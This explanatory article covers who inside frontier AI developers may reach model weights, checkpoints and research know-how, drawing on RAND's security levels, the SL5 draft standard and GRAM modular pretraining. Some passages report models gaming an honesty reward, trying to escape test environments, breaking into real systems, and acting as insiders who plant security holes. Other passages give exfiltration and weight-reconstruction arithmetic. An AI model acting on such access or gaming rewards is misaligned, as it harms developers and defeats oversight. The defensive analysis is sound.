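# Who may access the most capable AI models inside the companies that build them

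## The weights, checkpoints and copies that a developer has to protect

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies that build these models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, limit which employees may run a new model, change it, or read the files that make it up. They also decide what access to give outsiders, such as cloud operators and safety testers, and AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A model is easier to secure when few people and machines can reach it, but researchers need access to study and improve it.

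Most of these rules exist to protect the model's weights. A large language model is a very long calculation that turns some text into a prediction of the next piece of text, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation that training sets. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, made securing them the priority because they are the product of all the expensive computing power, data and research that go into a model. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which someone who copies the weights avoids. RAND says a thief would then need only the model's architecture and computers to run it on. The architecture is the layout of the calculation, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. Running the model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).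 The thief would also avoid the developer's filters and monitoring, which run on the developer's machines. Any tendency to refuse dangerous requests is copied with the weights, but whoever holds them can remove it with further training.

### One model from first training to release

Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion parameters, where each parameter is one of these numbers. That scale is realistic, since *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training software, includes tests on an internal model with two trillion.

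The work starts on a training cluster, a group of linked machines that must hold the weights in usable form because every step of training reads and changes them. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company builds its coding models, reports using 6,144 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) for a model less than a quarter the size of the imaginary one. In pretraining, the first phase, the model predicts trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the weights to improve its predictions slightly. Training researchers monitor the model's error and step in when it stops falling, while infrastructure engineers keep the machines running. Both groups work directly with the systems that hold these weights, which the software splits across many GPUs.

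Failures often interrupt large training runs. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites 419 unexpected failures in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training, almost eight a day. The training software therefore saves the model's state at intervals as checkpoints, from which the company can resume training or return to an earlier point. The system described in *TierCheck* keeps small, frequent updates in the memory of each machine and a neighbouring one, and sends complete checkpoints to remote storage, which would survive the loss of a whole rack. So copies of the model exist outside the training GPUs long before training is finished.

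Researchers also want the old checkpoints so they can make other models from them. Poolside's engineers averaged the ten most recent ones to get their final pretrained model. They also favoured a training schedule in which one mid-run checkpoint can be the starting point for several short runs on different data mixtures, each of which produces another full set of weights.

A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers train it to do so in later phases, called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that gains in capability increasingly come from these phases. Post-training includes fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples. A team may produce dozens of fine-tuned variants and keep one.

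The next stage, reinforcement learning, requires many more copies of the model. *TensorHub* (2026), a paper on moving weights between machines, describes the process as a loop: the model writes answers, a scoring program or a person judges them, the trainer updates the weights, and the updated model writes the next answers. Writing the answers can take more than 90% of the time, so companies divide the work among groups of GPUs that each hold a complete copy of the model. Poolside used two to three GPUs to write answers for every GPU used for training, and sent them new weights after every second training step. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes sending weights to a serving system during training. The copies can also be far from the training cluster. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a research system that spreads them over several cloud providers or regions and keeps only the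 trainer in one place, but it does not show that any frontier developer works this way.

When a transfer happens every two training steps, software makes it without a person's approval, using a service account, which belongs to a program rather than an employee. Service accounts also start jobs, move checkpoints, run tests and restart what has crashed, and AI agents may work through them too. Poolside uses agents to design and run experiments, and gives them an entry point to the full history of its research and the associated files. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists Anthropic's recent security work. The first item is a cut in the "human and automated accounts with standing access" (permission that is always on) to systems that hold weights or customer data.

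Testing begins while training is still under way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. When a model declines to discuss weapons, testers learn very little about what it could do if someone got past the refusal, so they want a copy that will try to answer. The company's evaluation staff and safety researchers run these copies, and so do outside testers, who receive versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model reaches its answers from the numbers inside it as it runs, so they need access to those internals, which a chat window doesn't provide.

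At some point the company starts using the model for its own work. This is internal deployment, even if the company never releases the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers one such system, called Model 2. The news site SiliconANGLE reported at the time that Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. At this stage, the users include people who had no part in training the model, and the model itself works on the company's code.

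Product staff meanwhile prepare the version that customers will get. They may make compressed copies, which store each weight in fewer bits and so run on cheaper hardware. They also decide which safeguards to put around the model, which can turn one set of weights into two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, but a thief who stole one set of weights would have the model behind both.

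Customers of a closed model send it requests over the internet and never receive the files, but their requests may run on the same systems that the company's researchers use. At Poolside, one serving system handles automated tests, staff use, customer traffic and the generation of answers for reinforcement learning, and it can start a new copy of a model in seconds. Whoever controls that system is well placed to reach nearly every running copy the company has.

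### How large the files are

A company would normally store each working weight in two bytes. For one trillion parameters that makes 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB).

A training checkpoint is much bigger, because it has to hold the data needed to resume training where it stopped. Two-byte numbers are too coarse to accumulate millions of tiny adjustments, so the optimiser keeps its own four-byte copy of each weight. It also keeps two four-byte running averages for each weight, one of recent adjustment signals and one of their squares. Han and colleagues put the total at 14 bytes per parameter.

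| Contents of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | At one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Full-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of adjustment signals | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of their squares | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

These figures are illustrative and do not describe any company's model, but they agree with published measurements. *LLMTailor* (2026) puts a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the two-byte model, which is the same ratio. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports an actual checkpoint of 1,863 GiB, or almost exactly 2 TB, for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. That is 12 bytes per parameter, because the Olmo software leaves out the two-byte weights and rebuilds them from the full-precision copy when it loads the file. Saved this way, the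 checkpoint in the illustration would be 12 TB. Newer optimisers could make it smaller still; *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting checkpoints by more than half.

A thief who only wants to use the model needs just the 2 TB, not the full 14 TB. The running averages matter to someone who wants to continue the original training run without disruption. Someone who gets into the checkpoint store can also do what the Olmo software does and round the full-precision copy down to two bytes per weight before trying to move it.

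At four bits per weight, the imaginary model would shrink from 2 TB to about half a terabyte. Such compression lowers quality, though perhaps not by much. Poolside saw a noticeable drop when it first compressed its smaller model to four bits, but kept the loss to a minimum by leaving the last ten of forty layers at eight bits. If a company makes a compressed copy for its products, that copy is the easiest to steal because it is the smallest.

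RAND saw the size of frontier models as some protection, because large files are harder to copy unnoticed. Limits on outgoing data rely on the same idea. Size is less of an obstacle to running a stolen model. The GPUs in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* have about 298 gigabytes of memory each and come four to a machine. Seven of them could hold a 2 TB model, so two machines would be enough to run it, with some memory left for the computation. In reinforcement learning, a fleet of 4,000 GPUs generating answers, with eight GPUs per copy, would hold 500 complete copies of the model, each as useful to a thief as the one in the training cluster.

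### What the rules are meant to prevent

Theft is the most familiar of four harms, and a developer cannot recall a model once it has leaked. By 2024, RAND had identified one leak of a model that was near the frontier at the time, and a second case that arguably qualifies.

Sabotage of training is a less familiar threat. Someone who can alter the training data, the scoring program or a checkpoint could give the model a hidden flaw or loyalty, and every variant built from the altered checkpoint may inherit it. In the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic groups "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models under security and wants records complete enough to show that nobody has tampered with training.

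The third harm is misuse by staff, which the roadmap covers when it mentions preventing dangerous use "within Anthropic itself". An employee who would never get weapons advice from the public product might get it from a helpful-only copy on an internal tool, without stealing or altering anything.

The fourth harm could come from the model itself, with no human culprit. A model working inside a company has accounts and tools and helps write the code, and it could use this access in ways nobody authorised. In a risk assessment of April 2026, Anthropic described the danger as a model taking advantage of its access to influence decisions, or to insert security holes and exploit them. In July the company disclosed that Claude models under test had broken into real computer systems. Its roadmap now refers to insiders "both human and AI". This complicates the older view of security, in which the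 model was the asset to protect, because the model may now hold some of the credentials and may also help write the software that checks them.

Different harms depend on different permissions. A thief must be able to copy the weights and a saboteur must be able to change something, while a dishonest employee needs only to be able to run the model. A single rule about who has "access" would therefore be too strict for some staff and too loose for others.

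Researchers need access to these copies, however, because they study a model by running, altering and comparing them. In February 2026 Anthropic's researchers noticed that a model in reinforcement learning had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and to game a reward for honesty. They discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour began. To do this, they had to read the model's output, compare it with earlier behaviour, and have access to the old checkpoint. In a later safety experiment, they deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training environments to test whether learning to cheat makes a model more dangerous in general. In simulations, the altered model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the same model before that training did nothing so severe.

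Commercial researchers also want access to checkpoints. Poolside took five weeks to train and release its smaller model, and it credits a setup in which any researcher can trace the origins of any checkpoint and branch off from it. It is unclear from the company's account how much of that speed came from open access and how much from good automation.

As one way to ease the conflict, RAND suggested letting people use a model through an interface that answers requests without releasing the weights file. It observed that most uses do not require free read access to the full weights. This approach seems plainly right for product staff and ordinary internal users. It is harder to apply to the people who train altered variants or examine a model's internals, whose work also produces new copies most often.

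## Kinds of access and kinds of compartment

If a company gives employees an interface instead of the weights file, as RAND suggested, it still has to decide what the interface should offer. Even without the file, employees who type questions to a model can learn and steal very different things than employees who read the numbers inside it as it runs.

### Seven degrees of access

Outside testers have terms for different kinds of access because they have to negotiate it with each developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three classes. With black-box access, a tester sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access is unrestricted, including the ability to fine-tune. These classes are too broad for employees,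 because someone who fine-tunes a model through a company tool and someone who has a copy of the model file would both count as white-box. The table below uses narrower categories, ordered roughly by how close each is to the file.

| Degree of access | What it allows | What someone could take or do |
|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Asking questions and reading answers, with safeguards on | Collect enough answers to train an imitation |
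| Seeing the reasoning | Reading the working that the model writes before it answers | Collect richer material for an imitation |
| Running it without safeguards | Getting answers that the public product blocks | Get help with a weapon or a cyberattack |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further on chosen examples | Make a variant that no longer refuses, or one with a hidden flaw |
| Reading activations | Seeing the numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer | Infer the architecture and, with enough data, some of the weights |
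| Loading the weights in a job | Running one's own program on a company machine that holds the weights | Take whatever the program can send out, possibly the whole model |
| Copying the weights | Keeping the file somewhere else | Keep the model for good |

Most outside evaluators have only the access described in the first row. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which surveys practice up to December 2025, reports that only a few government institutes and similar partners had tested with deeper access, such as access to the model's reasoning. The reasoning helps a tester tell whether a model failed a task because it was unable to do it or because it declined to try.

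Access high in the table can still be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues count a model without refusals as black-box access because the tester still only sends queries, but they note that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to carry out a cyberattack. Two kinds of safeguard can be removed. Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, so an engineer can turn them off without changing the model. Refusals are part of the model's trained behaviour, and removing them usually means making another set of weights.

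Fine-tuning does not require the file either. A company can train the model on a researcher's examples using its own machines, then let the researcher query the result. But the researcher then decides what the new variant learns. A tool that lets people change activations as well as read them gives them similar influence over the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) notes that altering activations can bring out harmful behaviour, as altering weights can, so such a tool may be unsafe even if a read-only version would be safe.

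The last two rows differ only in the environment in which the program runs. A program that has loaded the weights can read all of them, and only the limits on what it can write elsewhere or send over the network keep the model inside. If those limits fail, anyone allowed to run a job can also copy the weights.

### Standing and temporary access

Any of these permissions can be standing or temporary. Charnock and colleagues mention that other industries give auditors accounts that shut off automatically, and the same approach works for staff. If a researcher needs the checkpoint store for four hours a week, a thief who takes over an account with standing access can get into the store at any of the week's 168 hours. With temporary access, the thief has to act during those four hours or persuade someone to grant more.

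Temporary access makes theft less likely but doesn't much reduce the amount that can be stolen. At one gigabyte per second, copying the 2 TB of weights in the earlier illustration would take 33 minutes, well within a four-hour window. A time limit therefore needs to be paired with an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave in a given time. Time limits also suit people better than software. A service account that sends out new weights every other training step needs access for weeks, and the closest equivalent to a time limit is a permission that expires when the training job ends.

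A time limit on access does not erase what someone has learned. An employee who reads a training recipe for an hour still knows it after their account closes and after they leave the company.

### Dividing files, systems and knowledge

A company can compartmentalise the model files, the systems that hold them, or knowledge of how it made them. An engineer who replaces faulty GPUs needs access to the machines but has no reason to open the model files. A product manager may query a model without being able to log in to the machine that runs it. Someone who designed the training method may know how to build the next model but not have permission to copy the current one.

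One kind of access can bring another. Full control of a machine usually brings control of the files on it, unless those files are encrypted with a key that the administrator lacks. Encryption protects a stored checkpoint better than a running model, whose weights have to be in usable form. Access to the weights may also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

OpenAI's handling of o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, is a well-known case of a company restricting what its own staff can know. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the company, described a practice called information tenting. Staff could get information only about projects to which OpenAI had formally admitted them, and the restrictions covered code, data and conversations, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*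 (2025), which relayed the story. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that those working on o1, then codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had clearance. At first, "you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Later, OpenAI began giving people access to the parts they needed while keeping them out of others.

SiliconANGLE connected OpenAI's stricter security with DeepSeek, a Chinese company accused of training its R1 model on ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular incident. The dates support OpenAI's statement for o1, which it developed in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A tent would not stop someone from training on a model's outputs, because that does not require knowing how the developer built the model.

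RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. It might be a new architecture, a way of cleaning data, or a trick that makes a trained model cheaper to run. The paper cites an estimate that such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that estimate, a year of insights improves performance nearly as much as tripling one's computing power.

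The study lists 44 ways to steal an insight. It takes 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights, and they range from stolen passwords and bribes to break-ins. The other six are specific to know-how:

- recruiting or questioning former employees
- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- watching or listening from outside the premises
- watching or listening from inside them
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
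- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

A company can keep weights on servers and off laptops, but people can see, remember and repeat an insight. It exists in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who uses it, and it may be very small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. They mention attention, the mechanism at the centre of modern language models, as something that could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A limit on outbound data that would catch a 2 TB transfer would not catch that leak. However, a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights are already a working model.

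The study proposes five levels of protection that parallel RAND's levels for model weights. Its appendix illustrates them with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a recipe that makes training much cheaper, and she needs to know how the recipe's benefits depend on the data.

| Level | Meant to stop | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | She opens the other team's files, as any logged-in employee can |
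| 2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who shares a summary |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A cleared colleague writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel, which raises an alert because no such transfer has happened before |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Two people approve the transfer, her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it after a leak, and each team's data has its own encryption keys |
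| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | She does not know who works on the recipe; two people hand over the summary on a removable drive, and the teams work in separate secure buildings |

Level 2 depends on managers' judgement. From level 3 up, software enforces the boundaries, and staff get privileged access only when a task calls for it. Dr. Chen stops receiving the recipe at level 2, well before the expensive measures begin. The higher levels mostly add resistance to someone who deliberately collects material from many teams or breaks into their systems.

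These levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them against real attackers. RAND consulted twenty specialists through a workshop, worksheets and interviews, but only one had expertise in AI research, compared with four each in security engineering and security leadership. The levels are probably a better guide to what would stop a thief than to how research teams could work under them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that an internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an employee material from a compartment the employee cannot enter, a gap that a chart of teams would miss.

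### Cases that test the definitions

Interpretability researchers can do much of their work without the model's weight files, through an interface that runs the model and returns selected activations, the numbers it computes internally. Charnock and colleagues recommend this arrangement for outside testers. It can still leak information about the model, since even log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, can reveal its internal dimensions.

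Unrestricted access to activations would reveal far more. Much of a language model consists of linear layers, which multiply an input *x* by a grid of weights *W* to produce an output *y*, so that *y = Wx*. If *x* contains 10,000 numbers, then 10,000 independent pairs of inputs and outputs are enough to solve for *W*. Running one long document through the model could supply them, although rounding errors would raise the number needed. But the outputs in those pairs contain as many numbers as *W* does. Rebuilding a whole model this way would therefore require extracting at least as much data as the model's file contains, so a cap on the volume of activations protects the weights too. The cap need not hinder researchers who run their analysis inside the protected system and take out only a graph.

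*A user who trains an imitation on the model's answers* is doing distillation, which needs only the first degree of access. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. The user copies no files and enters no compartment, so rules about weights and knowledge do not cover the case, and the company has to monitor patterns of use. An employee could be better placed than a customer to do this, with an unreleased model, visible reasoning and perhaps no cap on queries, so a company that monitors only its customers could miss it.

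*A compressed or fine-tuned copy.* A four-bit copy is easier to steal than the original, so it needs at least the same protection. The sensible default is for every derived file to inherit its source's restrictions until someone shows that it has lost the abilities that justified them. RAND's level 4 for know-how includes a mechanism that could enforce this default, in which the operating system tags whatever a program makes from a sensitive file and blocks the tagged data from leaving. Adapters are an awkward exception because low-rank adaptation (LoRA) stores the result of fine-tuning as a small separate file that is useless without the original model. But if a colleague already has that model, an adapter that removes its refusals is dangerous.

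*Late checkpoints.* A checkpoint saved 95% of the way through pretraining has already taken 95% of the computing power used in that phase. It has not had post-training, so it has not learned to refuse harmful requests. A thief could finish the training, or average several late checkpoints, as Poolside did with its own. The computing power already used to train a checkpoint is therefore a better guide to how closely to guard it than whether the run has ended.

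*Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.* These two products share the same weights and are separated by safeguards outside them. When Anthropic launched version 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened Fable's traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation. Anthropic sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos users, at first a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, got the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on.

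Anthropic can change what each group of users may do without retraining the model, as it did in version 5.1 when it began letting Fable users search source code for vulnerabilities. But these limits apply only to people who use the model through the classifiers, so an employee who can load the weights in a job has access to Mythos. Even for ordinary users, the limits are strong but not absolute. Testers in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request) in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

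The US government restricted access by nationality instead. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both products, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The directive treated the two as one model, despite Fable's extra safeguards. Anthropic suspended access and later restored it.

### Putting hazardous knowledge in removable parts

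A classifier is meant to stop a model from outputting certain knowledge, but it leaves that knowledge in the weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method for making the knowledge removable. Researchers at AE Studio, a technology company, worked on it with Anthropic.

Each layer of a language model contains a block of artificial neurons that does much of its processing. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a small module for each hazardous subject. The layer's output is the sum of the core's output and that of every module switched on:

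*output = core(input) + m₁·module₁(input) + m₂·module₂(input) + …*

Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training then steers each subject into its own module:

1. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both help to predict the text. The virology module always learns from the result. The core learns from it only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment.
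2. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns. Now and then the software also switches on a random module, so that the core gets used to working with or without it.
3. After training, an engineer deletes a module or sets its *m* to zero, and most of what the model learned specifically about that subject goes with it.

GRAM's four modules gave sixteen combinations of subjects from one training run. The alternative, leaving hazardous texts out of the training data, takes a separate run for each combination.

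Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering.

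The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering. Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each subject. GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering, whereas a method that suppresses knowledge after ordinary training lost most of its effect. LoRA adapters trained on top of a filtered model did about as well as GRAM overall, but interfered with one another when several were active.

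GRAM's tolerance of imperfect labels may be its most useful result for a real company, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. When the researchers took the labels off half the data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where a lower score means better removal. This is probably because a module already specialised in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts, though the researchers have not confirmed it.

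The method worked at seven model sizes up to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as models grew. Even the largest of these models is tiny beside a frontier model. The gap is also relative, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that larger models are still better than smaller ones, in absolute terms, at the subjects removed from them. A score of 0.6 does not mean that a model knows nothing about a subject, and the tests measured how well models predict text, which is only indirect evidence of whether they could help someone make a weapon.

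In principle, GRAM could let one set of weights serve staff with different permissions. Most employees would use the core alone, a vetted biosecurity team would also have the virology module, and testers would have every module. For people who only send queries, this resembles what Anthropic already does with classifiers, but it would be more robust because a jailbreak cannot restore a missing module.

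Staff with deeper access would benefit more. If the company stored the modules as separate files under separate permissions, a researcher could load the core, read its activations and fine-tune it without receiving the virology module. If every module stayed in the same file, anyone who could load that file could switch the modules back on.

An employee with a GPU allocation and a library of public virology papers could train on far more than half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect more data to restore some of the knowledge even in filtered models. The core would still be worth stealing, since it keeps nearly all the model's general ability. Cybersecurity is particularly hard to separate because finding a flaw in software draws on the same skills as writing it, and staff need the model to write software. The researchers have not tested whether the separation survives post-training.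 Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that none of its production models use GRAM and that it is unsure whether any will.

A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a further doubt in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*. A model that can learn as it works might rediscover what its developer removed. An internal agent with a search tool may be able to look it up, since much of the virology used in these experiments came from a public archive of papers.

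## What security standards, company policies and laws ask about insiders

A company that gives its staff different permissions has to decide which of them to guard against. In security terms, an insider is someone with legitimate access who might misuse it, give in to blackmail, or lose control of an account to an attacker. Security standards, company policies and laws differ widely in what they expect developers to do about insiders, and the most detailed of these documents are voluntary.

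### RAND's 38 attack methods and five security levels

Most discussions of the subject start from *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 report on how someone might steal a model and what could stop them. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and only two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers used the interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, which are methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to appear, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

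Four of the methods run unauthorised code on the developer's machines. Four more use stolen or guessed credentials, four attack the system that checks those credentials, and three bypass that system, for example by finding a second copy of the weights with weaker protection. Five are specific to AI, including distillation. Three involve reaching a disconnected network or intercepting signals, seven need physical access (the most extreme is a military takeover), and three go through suppliers. RAND calls the last five human intelligence. A thief may bribe an employee, extort one, get an accomplice hired, use leverage over the whole organisation, or obtain access that the organisation approves.

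Insiders matter well beyond those five. An employee already has a working account and a building pass, while an outsider would need to use some of the other methods to get them. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but they disagreed widely on how feasible the human methods were for different attackers.

RAND then described five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

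| Level | Meant to stop | Who has access | Where copies may be | Vetting | How staff reach the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees | Mostly ordinary cloud data centres | None listed, only basic training | No set route, but a log records each account |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Relevant employees, including the full development team | Servers only, never laptops | None listed, but regular training and mock phishing attacks | From the internal network, with a hardware security key |
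| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access | A few central locations | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with access | Through reviewed functions, a server with limited output, or an isolated network |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | As SL3, and no one or two people can enter the protected area without further approval | Setups physically separate from everything else | A stronger insider programme, with occasional integrity tests | Through single-purpose hardware, with a physical cap on outgoing data |
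| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | As SL4, with supervision for everyone | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production | Security equivalent to that for the most sensitive US secrets | Through very few, strictly limited connections |

The requirements for insiders change most at SL3. RAND left insiders out of its threat model for SL2, even though it called them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company can therefore fully meet SL2 and still have little to stop a researcher from taking a model.

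SL3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts what comes out. Up to 50 may work on the weights directly, on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. People who only send queries don't count towards these limits. Nobody has permanent access, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

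RAND gives no calculation behind the three numbers, and its experts disagreed about how low they should be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND proposed the kind of restricted interface described earlier, which makes the number of people with access matter less.

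The number of people with access still matters when an interface limits how much each person can take out. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte (GB) a month, and advises companies to assume that a thief will compress the weights to four bits each. At that precision, the one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier illustration takes up about 500 GB. One researcher using the whole quota to steal it would need almost 42 years. A hundred researchers working together, or an attacker who controlled all their accounts, would need five months.

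RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year. For a 2 TB model, that is 20 GB, which is less than two researchers would use at 1 GB a month each. RAND's example figures are therefore inconsistent for a model this size, and a company would have to set much smaller quotas or allow far fewer than 100 users. RAND said that choosing the right threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly over whether output limits work at all.

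The case for vetting and monitoring staff rests partly on past thefts. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking information, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to teach staff what to report, but it is weaker evidence about professional spies, because the report includes only people who were caught and convicted.

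At SL4, RAND wants at least 24 hours to pass before a change to the code that guards the weights takes effect, so that other people have time to see it. A second person's approval is no longer enough, because an attacker who controls several employees' devices could propose a malicious change from one and approve it from another overnight.

RAND meant the levels as a benchmark for security teams, not a standard that an auditor could certify. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

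### A draft standard for the highest level

Companies do not publish the security levels they have reached. In *Security*, a conference talk given in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The estimate was informal but based on working with the companies. Thiergart also said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, which SL2 forbids, and that a Google engineer had taken more than 500 documents about chip design from the company.

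Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. In March 2026 the group published version 0.1 of its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In it, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, because its internal models may then be worth more than the ones it sells.

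The draft covers 43 security controls in 10 families. Nearly all come from a general catalogue maintained by NIST, the US standards agency, and the task force explains how each should apply to AI. Only four belong to the families for staff security and insider programmes, while 20 concern suppliers or the protection of systems and communications.

This balance follows from the task force's timetable. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Six months is long enough to write new rules for staff, but not to build a shielded data centre. Chips take even longer, because manufacturers have to build security features into a processor before they finalise its design. The task force therefore began with what a company must order years ahead, and left many other necessary controls to later versions.

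The standard requires all work on the most sensitive models to be done on a network with no outside connections. Small Weight Enclaves inside this network contain the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those for training, fine-tuning and interpretability. Each enclave must be in a single building and may not connect to other enclaves over a network, so staff who need to move more data than the outgoing limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives. Only tested and digitally signed programs can run inside an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments that AI models design and carry out take place elsewhere on the isolated network.

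All parts of the network, including the offices where people use it, must be inside Red Zones. These are rooms built largely to US government rules for handling secret intelligence, with continuous walls, shielding against radio signals, and double doors that admit one person at a time.

Thiergart and colleagues give every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the person and their references. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel, and custodians must accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Two people, including at least one custodian, must authorise any operation on the weights.

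Only people cleared to SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including staff at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time, and two authorised people must always be present. Researchers can use the network only from inside a Red Zone, so the entry rule, taken literally, requires a company either to clear most of its research staff to the level intended for custodians or to find escorts for them every working day. The draft sets no maximum number of custodians, so it leaves open the question that divided RAND's experts.

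The draft has companies rescreen custodians every 13 months, which is less demanding than the extensive screening RAND wanted every six months at SL3, two levels below the draft's. More intensive monitoring between screenings may make up for some of the difference.

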